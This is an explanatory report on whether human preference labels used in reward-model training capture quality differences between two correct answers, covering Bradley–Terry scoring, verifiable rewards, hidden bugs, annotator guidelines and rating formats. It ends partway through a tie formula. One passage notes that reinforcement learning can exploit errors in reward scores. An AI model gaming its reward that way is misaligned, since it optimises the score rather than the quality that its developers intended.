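# Whether human preference labels can capture quality differences between several correct answers

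## What a preference label records and how it trains a model

A preference label is a person's judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The prompt is a request to a language model, and the answers usually come from one or more such models. The person judging, called an annotator, is often a paid worker. Developers use these labels to train language models through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) considered three public collections of between 38,000 and 112,000 pairs of answers each. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks for which the company engages crowd workers.

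Preference labels suit questions that have no right answer. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asks which is better. The answer depends only on which poem the reader likes more. In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls preference data a proxy signal, because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a model's output.

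Many prompts do have right answers, though, and people compare those answers too. In this report, an answer is correct if it meets the task's stated standard, such as passing a set of tests or matching a reference result. A both-correct pair is two correct answers to the same prompt. One program may run faster than the other or be easier to read, and one explanation may be more honest about its weak points. Speed, clarity and honesty are criteria, meaning properties on which a person can compare answers. It is far from obvious which criteria a label on a both-correct pair reflects.

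### From a choice to a score

The pipeline starts with a prompt and two answers sampled from a language model, which generates text with some randomness and so can answer the same prompt differently. An annotator reads both answers and picks one. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, of the same course, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the dataset records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the annotator's reason. The entry would be the same whether the annotator chose the answer for its accuracy, for its detail or because they disliked "and stuff".

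Next the developer fits a reward model to many such choices. This is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r, for each answer. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being the annotator's choice. With a gap of 0.2, it predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scored answer about 55% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change them. Using one reward model, Chang and colleagues obtained average scores of 17.06 for chosen answers and 12.08 for rejected ones in a collection of pairs from a public chatbot comparison site. In an older collection, HH-RLHF, the averages were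 −4.23 and −8.41. The gaps are of similar size, but the scores have no common zero, so their levels can't be used to rank the two collections against each other.

To fit the scores, training looks for the parameters that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm of each probability and flipping the sign gives the loss for one label:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

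The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, 0.60 when it leads by 0.2, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the chosen answer trails by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all labels.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives assumptions under which the formula holds. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. Under these assumptions, the gap measures how strongly annotators' choices favor one answer, which need not match how much better that answer is. A trivial flaw that every annotator notices and dislikes yields a large gap. If one program is ten times slower than another,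 but only on inputs that no annotator tries, the gap may be zero.

Preference datasets also contain few comparisons per answer. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public chatbot rankings, which use the same formula. One such ranking covered 130 models with more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. An answer in a training set is typically compared only once. That is too little to score it reliably on its own, so the reward model has to generalise from features that answers share. This is a concern for pairs of correct answers, because if fast programs in the training set also tend to have tidy comments, the labels alone may not determine whether the reward model learns to score speed or comments.

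In the last step, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read the new answers. Lambert gives the objective as the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting behaviour. Chang and colleagues used only the prompts from HH-RLHF in this step and took every reward from a ready-made reward model. Their model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark judged by another language model rose from 38.6% to 53.0%. They warn that a higher-scoring answer is not always better, and they put this stage last to limit how long training can exploit errors in the scores.

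### What an automatic check leaves out

For programs and mathematics, developers can instead have a computer check whether the answer is correct and use the result as the reward. In the coding stage of *Rufus-Air*, software extracts the program from each answer and runs it against up to 50 tests. The reward is 1 if the program passes all of them and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the software compares the final result with a reference. Developers favor these checks because they are reliable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing them over RLHF because every prompt in the training data allowed one, which avoided the need for a reward model whose noise could swamp the training signal.

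A reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing treats all correct answers alike. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight programs and four pass. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each passing program gets +1 and each failing one gets −1. A program that finishes in a second and one that takes a minute both get +1 if they pass. If all eight pass, every program gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, describe this problem for agents that repair software, where the attempts in a group can differ greatly in how well the agent went about the job. Chang and colleagues dealt with it by removing, before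 the coding stage, every problem that the model had solved in all four of its trial attempts. This is sensible for training on correctness, but it also removes the prompts that would have supplied the most pairs in which both answers are correct.

Preference labels could fill this gap, since a person can rank two programs that both pass. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combines the automatic check with a reward model. The check first sorts the answers into correct and incorrect. The reward model's scores then spread the answers out within each group, so that incorrect answers receive between −α and α and correct ones between 1 − β and 1 + β. With α and β both at 0.1, the lowest-scored correct answer gets 0.9, the highest-scored gets 1.1, and no incorrect answer gets more than 0.1. On mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check, a small model reached 66.3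 with this method, against 57.1 with the check alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

That is a good result for the method but weak evidence about ranking correct answers. The benchmark counts right answers, so it cannot show whether the correct answers became clearer or more elegant. Some of the gain probably comes from the reward model giving partial credit to right answers that the checking software wrongly failed. In a test on 250 hard-to-check problems, that software, which supplied the rewards, recognised only 38.6% of the correct answers.

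Wu and colleagues address the question more directly, although the language model judges its own attempts and no person takes part. Among successful repairs, it compares which attempt was more efficient, made a more targeted fix, avoided brittle changes and verified the outcome. Among failed repairs, it compares which made more useful progress. Ranking only the failures worked about as well as ranking both groups, or better, and used fewer resources. Ranking the successes therefore didn't increase the number of solved tasks, but that number doesn't measure whether the repairs were neater.

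Developers can reward some differences between correct answers without human labels. If speed matters, a developer can time the programs and put the time into the reward. Chang and colleagues did something similar with length. In their reasoning stage, they penalised answers in proportion to how far they exceeded the shortest correct answer in the group. Clarity, tone and candour can't be measured this way. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, contrasts automatic checks, which apply one explicit criterion, correctness, with human judgements, which can cover anything people value but usually lack a stated criterion. The criterion behind votes on the web, for example, varies by site. In some Reddit forums the top comment is the funniest one, while on a question-and-answer site for mathematics it tends to be the most correct.

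An independent measurement of quality makes preference labels easier to test but also less necessary. Without one, researchers have little to test the labels against except more human judgements.

### Three kinds of both-correct pair

How much can go wrong with a label depends on what separates the two answers, and it helps to give the cases names.

A **measurable pair** is two answers that a measurement can rank, such as two programs that sort the same list, one in half the time. *Themis* (2026), a project on reward models for code, assembles pairs of programs that differ in correctness, speed, memory use, security or readability, and for some of these criteria running the code settles the order. A good label names the answer that measures better, and an annotator who picks the other one has made a mistake. This assumes the annotator knows which measurement counts. If one program is faster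 and the other uses less memory, each criterion gives a clear order, but the overall choice depends on how much someone cares about each.

In a **taste pair**, the answers differ in a way that people notice and care about but that no measurement ranks. The standard example is whether code has more or fewer comments. A good label for such a pair records the choice the annotator would make again tomorrow, and a good set of labels reproduces the division of opinion among the people whose taste is supposed to count. If 70% of a company's programmers like sparse comments, the labels should split 70–30, and the minority's labels are not errors.

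A question of taste can sometimes be turned into one that can be measured. In *FunPRM* (2026), a paper on code generation, three computer-science researchers compared the readability of two systems' programs for 100 problems that both had solved correctly. They consistently preferred the system that splits its code into separate functions. This result reflects the taste of three people with similar training. One could instead measure readability by timing how long someone new to the code needs to find a bug in each program, and the result might or might not agree with the researchers' preference.

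The answers in an **equivalent pair** differ in no way that matters for the purpose at hand. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models, uses the example of a request to name a colour of the rainbow, to which "red" and "green" are equally good replies. A good label for an equivalent pair is a tie, meaning that neither answer is better. If the annotator has to choose, no single label can be good. At best, the choices over many such pairs fall evenly and do not follow some irrelevant feature, such as which answer was on the left. Even this may be optimistic, since *Vibe-Eval* (2024), a test suite for models that handle images as well as text, warns that asking directly for a ranking pushes annotators towards arbitrary choices where a tie would be apt. The Bradley–Terry formula above does not allow for ties, although extended versions do.

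Suppose 100 annotators label one pair and split 50–50. An even split is expected if the pair is equivalent. If it is a taste pair, half of them may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. If it is a measurable pair, the annotators have failed to detect a real difference. The Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of zero in all three cases, and the labels can't be used to tell the cases apart.

Agreement and validity help to tell these situations apart. Agreement is how often different annotators give the same label to the same pair. Validity is whether a label measures the quality that its users take it to measure. Agreement does not guarantee validity, since a hundred annotators might all pick the program with the tidier layout because they wrongly believe it is faster. Low agreement is not always a defect either, since on taste pairs it may reflect real differences in what annotators prefer.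 The evidence therefore needs to show whether, when both answers are correct, people's labels follow the quality a developer wants the model to learn or something else that is easier to see.

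## Choosing the pairs and instructing the annotators

A researcher studying differences between correct answers first needs pairs in which both answers are correct. If one answer contains an error that the researcher missed, an annotator may spot it and choose the other answer, and the researcher will mistake a judgement of correctness for a judgement of style. The researcher also has to tell the annotators what to compare, and the wording of those instructions partly determines the result.

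### Finding two correct answers

The easiest way to get pairs of correct answers is to sample many answers to one prompt, run an automatic check on each, and pair up those that pass. The selection doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of quality, and the supply of pairs is nearly unlimited. However, programs can pass their tests and still have bugs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) took 20,375 programs that had passed the official tests on AtCoder, a programming contest site, and had five AI coding agents write new tests designed to make programs fail. A failure counted only if the test input was legal under the problem's rules and independent accepted solutions supported a different output. At least 906 of the programs (4.4%) had bugs. Less thorough tests miss more bugs. Of 596 programs written by language models that had passed only the sample tests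 published with newer contest problems, at least 63 (10.6%) had logic errors.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra machine-generated tests cut the average share of incorrect programs that pass every test from 8.27% to 2.11%. Someone building pairs also needs to know the share of passing programs that are incorrect, which depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 500 of them correct, and all the correct ones pass. If 8.27% of the incorrect programs also pass, that adds about 41 programs, or 7.6% of all those that pass. If the problem is so hard that only 100 programs are correct, about 74 incorrect ones pass, and the share is 43%. The extra tests would reduce these shares to about 2% and 16%. However, on 134 of 257 problems, they also rejected some programs that had counted as correct, in some cases because the tests were too strict.

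In mathematics, checking the final result does not test the reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists ways in which a bad argument can reach the right number. In a "miracle step", a solution goes through several invalid steps and then states the correct equation without deriving it. In a numerical coincidence, the mistakes happen to cancel. For example, a problem asks for m + n, and the wrong values give the same sum as the right ones because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 are both 29. When people annotated flawed solutions of this sort for *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), most of the errors they found were logical fallacies and guesses. Whether such a solution counts as correct depends on the stated standard, since it may be enough for someone who only wants the number but not for a student who wants to learn the method.

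In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) added a second check for this reason. They compared proofs by different language models on qualities such as conciseness and simplicity, and only where both proofs were correct. A language model first compared each final answer with the reference, then checked that every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. On a sample of 200 solutions, this filter was right 93.5% of the time.

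The researchers also tried leaving out the filter. With the filter, their ratings imply that a proof by GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, is more concise than one by the much weaker Step 3.5 Flash in about 82% of comparisons. Without it, the figure falls to about 45%, because the weaker model's wrong proofs are often short and vague. They saw similar shifts when they required the right final answer but allowed gaps in the argument. Hidden errors are therefore worse than random noise. Because wrong answers tend to look simple, the errors in a study of whether people like simple answers will be concentrated on one side of the comparison.

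Answers to many prompts, such as requests for an essay or for advice, cannot be checked automatically. For these prompts, a developer can first ask people to rate the correctness of each answer, then pair answers with the same high rating. On the five-point scale NVIDIA's annotators used for the dataset described below, a 5 means that the answer is completely correct and lacks no necessary detail, while a 4 allows for a little missing information, so two answers rated 5 could form a both-correct pair. This method works for almost any subject, but raters miss errors, as tests do, and they may be more forgiving of an answer that reads well. It is also risky to have the same person give the correctness ratings and the preference label, because an annotator who dislikes an answer's style may mark down its correctness, which removes the pair from the set. Pairing answers rated 4 is even riskier,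 because they may be missing different information.

A third method is to change a single property of a correct answer, for instance by deleting the comments from a program, and have annotators compare the two versions. If they consistently choose one version, and the researcher has randomised which version appears on the left, the edit must be the cause. This gives the cleanest evidence about a single criterion, but it is difficult to do with prose. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), legal annotators judged 300 comparisons again after the researchers had regenerated the weaker answer to reverse which of the two was longer. A regenerated answer can differ in more than length, so the analysis had to assume that the effects of all other differences stayed the same.

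An edited answer needs its own correctness check, because even an edit meant to preserve the content can break it. When Petrov and colleagues asked language models to shorten proofs without changing the argument, one model succeeded in 94.1% of cases and another in 88.1%. Edited pairs are also somewhat artificial. They can show that people prefer more comments to fewer, other things being equal, but not how much speed people would give up for them.

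### How hidden errors add up

Suppose that 4% of the answers that passed a check are wrong, which is close to the AtCoder rate, and that errors occur independently. The chance that both answers in a pair are correct is then 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, so about 7.8% of pairs contain a wrong answer, nearly twice the rate for single answers. Out of 10,000 pairs, 768 have one wrong answer and 16 have two. If errors cluster on tricky problems, fewer pairs are affected because wrong answers are more often paired with each other, but the share can't fall below 4%. Xie and colleagues found a 10.6% error rate among answers that passed sample tests. At that rate, 20% of pairs would contain a wrong answer if errors were independent.

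How much this matters depends on what annotators notice. If a bug shows up only on an input that nobody tries, the label reflects something other than correctness, and the developer sometimes rewards a wrong program. If annotators spot the bug, they will choose the other program, and their labels on these pairs will reflect correctness.

In an extreme case, annotators are indifferent to length but always spot errors, and the wrong program is always the shorter one. The longer program then wins all 768 pairs with one wrong answer and half of the remaining 9,232, which makes 5,384 wins out of 10,000. The researcher would report a 53.8% preference for longer programs, even though the annotators don't care about length. At this error rate, a preference only a few percentage points above 50% on both-correct pairs is weak evidence that annotators care about length. A 70% preference is much stronger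 evidence, since hidden errors alone could not produce it.

### The instructions for HelpSteer3-Preference

Few developers publish the instructions they give to annotators. NVIDIA did so for a public dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The dataset contains 40,476 labelled pairs, of which 8,857 concern code. The prompts come from people's conversations with chatbots, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each one.

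Scale AI, a data-labelling company, recruited the annotators for general, science and code prompts, and Translated, a translation company, recruited those for other languages. Code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and science annotators needed a relevant degree. Three to five people labelled each pair independently. They marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better, or marked both as invalid, but could not declare a tie. They could search the web but could not use language models. The dataset also includes each annotator's justification for the choice, written in 10 to 50 words.

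For each pair, the researchers then kept only the three labels closest to one another. If these differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3, they dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something important. They also left out of reward-model training any pair whose average rounded to zero. This filtering gives cleaner data, but it removes the pairs that depend on taste and on which competent people hold strong, opposite views.

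Besides following the general guidelines, annotators for code had to consider whether the program had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed an established coding style, both of which are visible in the code. Annotators rated five qualities: correctness and completeness, clarity, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness. Speed and memory use were not on the list. An annotator could count speed towards helpfulness but didn't have to, so the labels might not favor the faster of two correct programs even if every annotator followed the instructions perfectly.

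The guidelines also specify how strong a preference annotators should record. The table groups the main rules by whether one answer contains an error that the other doesn't.

| Label | If an error separates the answers | If both answers are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | Only a minor difference in quality | Minor differences in clarity or formatting, or personal preference; if tied, the shorter answer |
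| Better | One answer misses some instructions or misleads, while the other is completely wrong | One answer is significantly clearer or better formatted |
| Much better | One answer is entirely correct, while the other has a major mistake | Major differences in readability and formatting |

Under these rules, a large difference in formatting gets the same label as a major mistake. NVIDIA decided in advance how much style counts. If it had told annotators to mark every difference in formatting as "slightly better", the same people would have recorded weaker preferences on the same pairs. A label of "better" on a pair of correct answers therefore partly reflects the guidelines, and developers should read them before using preference strength in training.

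Annotators who follow the rule for ties will all choose the shorter answer when two answers are equivalent. They will agree perfectly on these pairs even if none of them cares about length, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn to score shorter answers higher. Even if that is desirable, the labels would not be evidence that people prefer short answers.

### Ranked criteria and overall judgements

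NVIDIA gave annotators a ranked list of criteria, but put overall helpfulness, which includes all the others, at the top, above correctness. In a stricter ranking, correctness decides first and style counts only if the answers are otherwise tied. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) used an instruction of this kind in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, where they studied whether misleading hints in a prompt cause models to give wrong answers. They used the human labels to check their automatic scoring, not for training.

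Annotators saw the reference answer and two anonymous responses, and could choose A, B, a tie, or "both bad / cannot judge". They were to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the two responses were equally correct and handled the hint equally well. Each of the 1,500 pairs had one annotator, and 36.5% of the labels were ties. On the 250 pairs whose questions contained no hint, the annotators agreed with the automatic scorer 98.4% of the time. The scorer compares only final answers, so the annotators must rarely have used style to choose between two correct responses, although the instructions allowed it.

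A strict ranking of criteria stops good formatting from outweighing an error, which helps when some supposedly correct answers are wrong. But it may produce little except ties when both answers are correct. This version also doesn't specify which response should win if one is more fluent and the other is better formatted.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a person, asked participants for an overall judgement. They chose the answer they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. The instructions did not tell them to treat more personalised answers as better. This question works well for taste pairs, because the researcher wants to know how each participant weighs the criteria. It works poorly for measurable pairs, because a participant who can't tell which program is faster will choose on some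 other ground, and the label won't show what that ground was.

Other instructions fall between these two. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators with at least a master's degree compared long research reports. Their guidelines listed four dimensions, with good and bad signs for each, and a calibration exercise helped them interpret the dimensions the same way. For each pair, they had to choose one report and give the main reason in one to three sentences. The researchers suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes per pair and flagged any pair that took less than three minutes.

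There is good reason to track how long annotators spend reading, because a careful definition of clarity doesn't help if they stop halfway through an answer. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators tend to skip the later part of an answer, especially the one they reject, and suggests asking comprehension questions about that part.

The narrowest kind of instruction names a single criterion. Petrov and colleagues had people compare proofs on one quality at a time and allowed them to state no preference. Agreement was above 80% for computational ease, simplicity, insight and even elegance, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of two annotators has a preference. It was 58.2% for conciseness, which sounds like the most objective criterion. The annotators explained that the proofs were wordy in different ways, and that their choice depended on which redundant parts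 they focused on. Naming a criterion is therefore not always enough, and conciseness needed a definition, such as how much text one could delete without losing a step of the argument.

The same researchers point out that a short proof may be ideal for an expert but useless to a student. Two annotators who imagine different readers can disagree about clarity without either being wrong. Telling annotators which kind of reader to imagine removes this source of disagreement, but the labels then apply only to that kind of reader.

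### What a ranked rule discarded

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* shows what can happen to pairs of correct answers when a ranked rule is applied automatically. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) wanted models to rely on the legal texts they were given and to decline to answer when those texts don't settle the question. Four language models answered each of 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, six times, each time with a different set of passages. Three of the six sets included the passage needed for the answer. This gave 2,400 answers. The four models' answers to the same question with the same passages form six pairs, so there were 3,600 comparisons in total.

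A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each answer separately, and a fixed rule turned these judgements into preference labels, so no person assigned them. If the passages contained the needed text, the rule compared the answers on four points in order: whether they attempted the question, whether the passages supported them, whether they were correct, and whether they were complete. The first point on which the answers differed determined the preference. If the needed text was missing, the rule ranked an answer that declined to respond above one that did not. The researchers discarded all ties.

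The researchers kept only 1,220 of the 3,600 comparisons. In 957 of these, one model had answered and the other had declined. Support from the passages decided 169 pairs, correctness decided 56, and completeness decided 38 (about 3%) after a tie on correctness. The 2,380 discarded comparisons include every case in which both answers were supported, correct and complete. One of those answers may have been far clearer than the other, but clarity was not a criterion. The researchers had also left out conciseness, partly because it is often subjective in legal answers.

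This was reasonable for their purpose, but the pairs would be almost useless to a developer who wants a reward model to rank correct answers, and the total of 1,220 doesn't show that. Developers can check for this by counting how many pairs each criterion decided, as Franzone and colleagues did, before training on them.

Three other language models repeated the judgements to test whether the labels depended on the choice of judge. The labels kept their direction for 91.7% of the pairs and reversed for only 1.2%. This is high agreement, but no legal experts checked the labels, and the models could share the same mistakes.

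A reward model could also learn to score length from the surviving pairs, because a typical refusal was about 11 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the answer paired with it was around 100. The researchers rewrote the refusals and other rejected answers to bring the lengths closer together. An eight-billion-parameter model identified the preferred answer 61.9% of the time when trained on the original pairs and 81.8% when trained on the rewritten ones. The test pairs also included rewritten answers, which probably explains part of the gain.

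### A sample instruction

Suppose two Python programs merge overlapping bookings for a meeting room, and both pass every test. One is a single dense loop, and the other uses several small functions. The developer wants to know which is easier to modify. The instruction below defines "easier to modify" in terms of a specific change and describes the person who has to make it. Annotators can choose a tie or report an error that the tests missed. Because the question is so narrow, the labels will not show which program people prefer overall.

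In this example, annotators compare two programs, A and B, that merge overlapping room bookings and have passed all our tests. They judge which program would be easier to change, without introducing a mistake, so that bookings less than ten minutes apart also merge. They imagine the change being made by a programmer who has used Python for two years and has never seen the code. Annotators read both programs to the end before answering, ignore how fast they run, and consider comments and length only if these would help or hinder the programmer in making this change. They can choose A, B, no real difference, or that at least one program looks wrong, in which case they give an input on which they think it fails. Those who choose A or B point to the lines that decided it and explain why in one sentence.

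## Choosing the answer scale

Annotators can only report what the answer scale allows. The sample instruction includes two room-booking programs, a dense loop (A) and a version with small functions (B). An annotator might consider both programs good and find B a little easier to change. The table shows what they might record in five common formats.

| Format | Likely label | What the label leaves out |
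|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between A and B | B | Whether B won clearly or narrowly |
| Graded strength, from "A much better" to "B much better" | B slightly better | Whether either program is any good |
| Choice of A, B or a tie | B, or a tie | How much better B is, or the reason for the tie |
| Separate ratings from 1 to 5 | A: 4, B: 4 | Any difference smaller than one point |
| Marking every acceptable answer | A and B | Any preference between the two |

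A forced choice gives the developer a usable label for every pair, but an annotator who sees no difference has to invent a preference. Graded strength separates close calls from clear ones, although one annotator's "slightly better" may be another's "better". A tie can mean that the programs are equally easy to change, that the annotator can't tell, or that each program has an advantage that offsets the other's. Of the five formats, only ratings and acceptability marks indicate whether the answers are good at all, since an annotator forced to choose could pick B even if both programs were terrible.

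Almost any of these scales will show the difference between a correct program and a broken one. When both programs are correct, the difference in quality is often so small that whether it appears in the data depends on the scale.

### Preferences between equally rated answers

The best-known evidence that comparisons capture finer differences than ratings comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of the NVIDIA dataset described above. Annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then compared the two answers to each prompt. The comparisons followed much the same procedure as in the later dataset. Three to five annotators compared each pair, and the researchers ruled out ties so that annotators couldn't avoid choosing.

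The comparisons mostly followed the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness. But among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. This is what one would expect if comparisons can detect smaller differences than ratings, since someone who gives two answers a 4 on a five-point scale may still prefer one of them.

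The 45.5% figure probably overstates how much finer comparisons are than ratings. "Consistent" here means that the average of the three most similar labels did not round to zero. If annotators saw no difference and chose at random which answer to call "slightly better", three annotators would all agree in 25% of pairs. With four annotators, at least three would agree in 62.5% of pairs, and with five, at least three always would. Some of the 45.5% may therefore be chance, and how much depends on how many people labelled each pair. The helpfulness ratings were also rounded averages. Two answers that averaged 2.67 and 3.33 would both count as a 3, so annotators may already have expressed some of these preferences in their ratings.

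People can share a real preference that does not follow quality. The guidelines included a rule that the shorter answer wins a tie, which produces consistent preferences between equivalent answers. They also ranked formatting above clarity, so a well-placed table could decide a pair. Equally rated answers include equally bad ones, so the 45.5% figure is not specific to pairs in which both answers are correct. Showing that the preferences track quality would require comparing them with an independent measurement, such as how long programmers take to change each program.

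### When ratings and comparisons conflict

Ratings and comparisons would seldom favour opposite answers if a comparison were simply a more precise rating. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested both methods on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and chose one or "equal". Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgements of three. They then converted the ratings into preferences, counting equal ratings as ties. The ratings and comparisons gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs.

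Most of these conflicts were mild. In about 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. In 14%, the ratings favored one answer and the comparisons favored the other. But both formats produced a preference in only about 41% of pairs, so they favored different answers in a third of those pairs. The two formats matched in 40.6% of all pairs, compared with about 33% expected by chance given how often each format produced each result.

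It is less clear that the format caused the conflict, since different people did the two tasks. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement within the comparison task by comparing three workers' majority vote with a fourth worker's answer. They gave half credit when only one side was a tie, and agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives about 63%, so workers who used different formats disagreed about as much as workers who used the same one. The format may still have had some effect, because the ratings and the comparisons each combined three workers' answers, which should have removed some of the noise.

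Bansal and colleagues conclude that raters favored denser answers, while people making comparisons favored accuracy. They base this on written explanations for 50 pairs, but one of their main examples suggests the opposite. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that used the word "peeling" and mentioned two people once each. Neither answer contained a blank. Two of the three people comparing the answers chose the longer one, and one of them called the other answer boring. The raters gave the longer answer 2, 1 and 2 for ignoring the instructions, and the shorter one 4, 4 and 5.

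The example suggests instead that raters check an answer against the task, while people comparing two answers look for differences between them. A shared fault then doesn't affect the choice, and neither does a shared merit such as correctness, so people decide on things like liveliness. A few examples can't establish this as a general rule, and length, at least, had no overall effect on the comparisons, since chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words.

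The two formats conflicted more often when the answers had close ratings. Where both formats produced a preference, the two answers' ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when the formats agreed and 1.28 when they disagreed. Many pairs of correct answers have close ratings, so the choice of format is more likely to affect their labels than the labels of pairs in which one answer is wrong.

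The format can also affect how good a trained model appears. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both produced by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt. People then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparison, the comparison-trained model's picks had a win rate 11.2 percentage points higher than answers chosen at random, while the rating-trained model's picks gained 5.3 points. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons will therefore get a more flattering result than one who tests with ratings.

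### Which format gives higher agreement

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a CoMeDi workshop paper, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) removed the main weakness of the earlier design by having the same people do both tasks. Their annotators were 33 students on a graduate computer-science course. Two students labelled each of 720 pairs, once by rating the answers separately and once by comparing them, at different times and in a different order.

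The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. On the full scales, kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. When only the direction of the preference counted, it was 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons. These students were no more reliable when they compared answers than when they rated them.

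A student's own ratings and comparison matched on 60% of pairs and favored opposite answers on 12%. That match is much better than the 40.6% that Bansal and colleagues found between different groups of people. Some of the remaining conflict is presumably inconsistency that would also appear if a student did the same task twice.

Only about a quarter of the pairs that strongly divided the students in one format did so in the other. A developer who discards contested pairs will therefore discard a largely different set depending on the format, which makes it hard to argue that those pairs are inherently ambiguous.

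Two other studies found slightly higher agreement for comparisons than for ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared them in pairs. The researchers converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same pairs so that they could measure agreement the same way for both formats. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.373 for the comparisons and 0.306 for the ratings. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a study of chatbot answers in ten Indian languages, reported 0.54 for comparisons and 0.49 for ratings. However, its ratings covered specific qualities such as grammar and invented facts, while its comparisons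 were overall judgements.

Differences in how the experts used the scale help explain the gap in the painting study. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1s and 5s) ranged from 10% to 81%. Two experts with identical taste can give very different ratings if one rarely gives 5s, and a comparison removes that problem. Comparisons helped most on overall quality and artistic conception, and least on coloration. However, the experts always compared the paintings after rating them, when they already knew the paintings. Paintings also have no correct answer, so the result applies best to taste pairs.

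None of the differences is large, and higher agreement would not make the labels more valid. Most annotators in the study by Watts and colleagues found comparisons easier because they didn't have to evaluate every aspect of an answer in detail. This is a drawback if the difference that matters is in an aspect they skipped.

Time is a weaker argument against comparisons than the painting study may make it seem. In that study, the comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the ratings about 7, mainly because 50 paintings form 1,225 possible pairs, and the experts compared about half of them. When a prompt has only two answers, one comparison replaces two ratings.

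### Formulas that allow ties

The Bradley–Terry model does not give ties a probability, so a developer who lets annotators declare ties needs a formula that does. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses two extensions of the model, one published by Rao and Kupper in 1967 and the other by Davidson in 1970. Both are easiest to write with the exponential of each answer's score, λ = exp(r).

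Rao–Kupper:

P(A preferred) = λ_A / (λ_A + νλ_B)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ_Aλ_B / [(λ_A + νλ_B)(λ_B + νλ_A)]

Davidson:

P(A preferred) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

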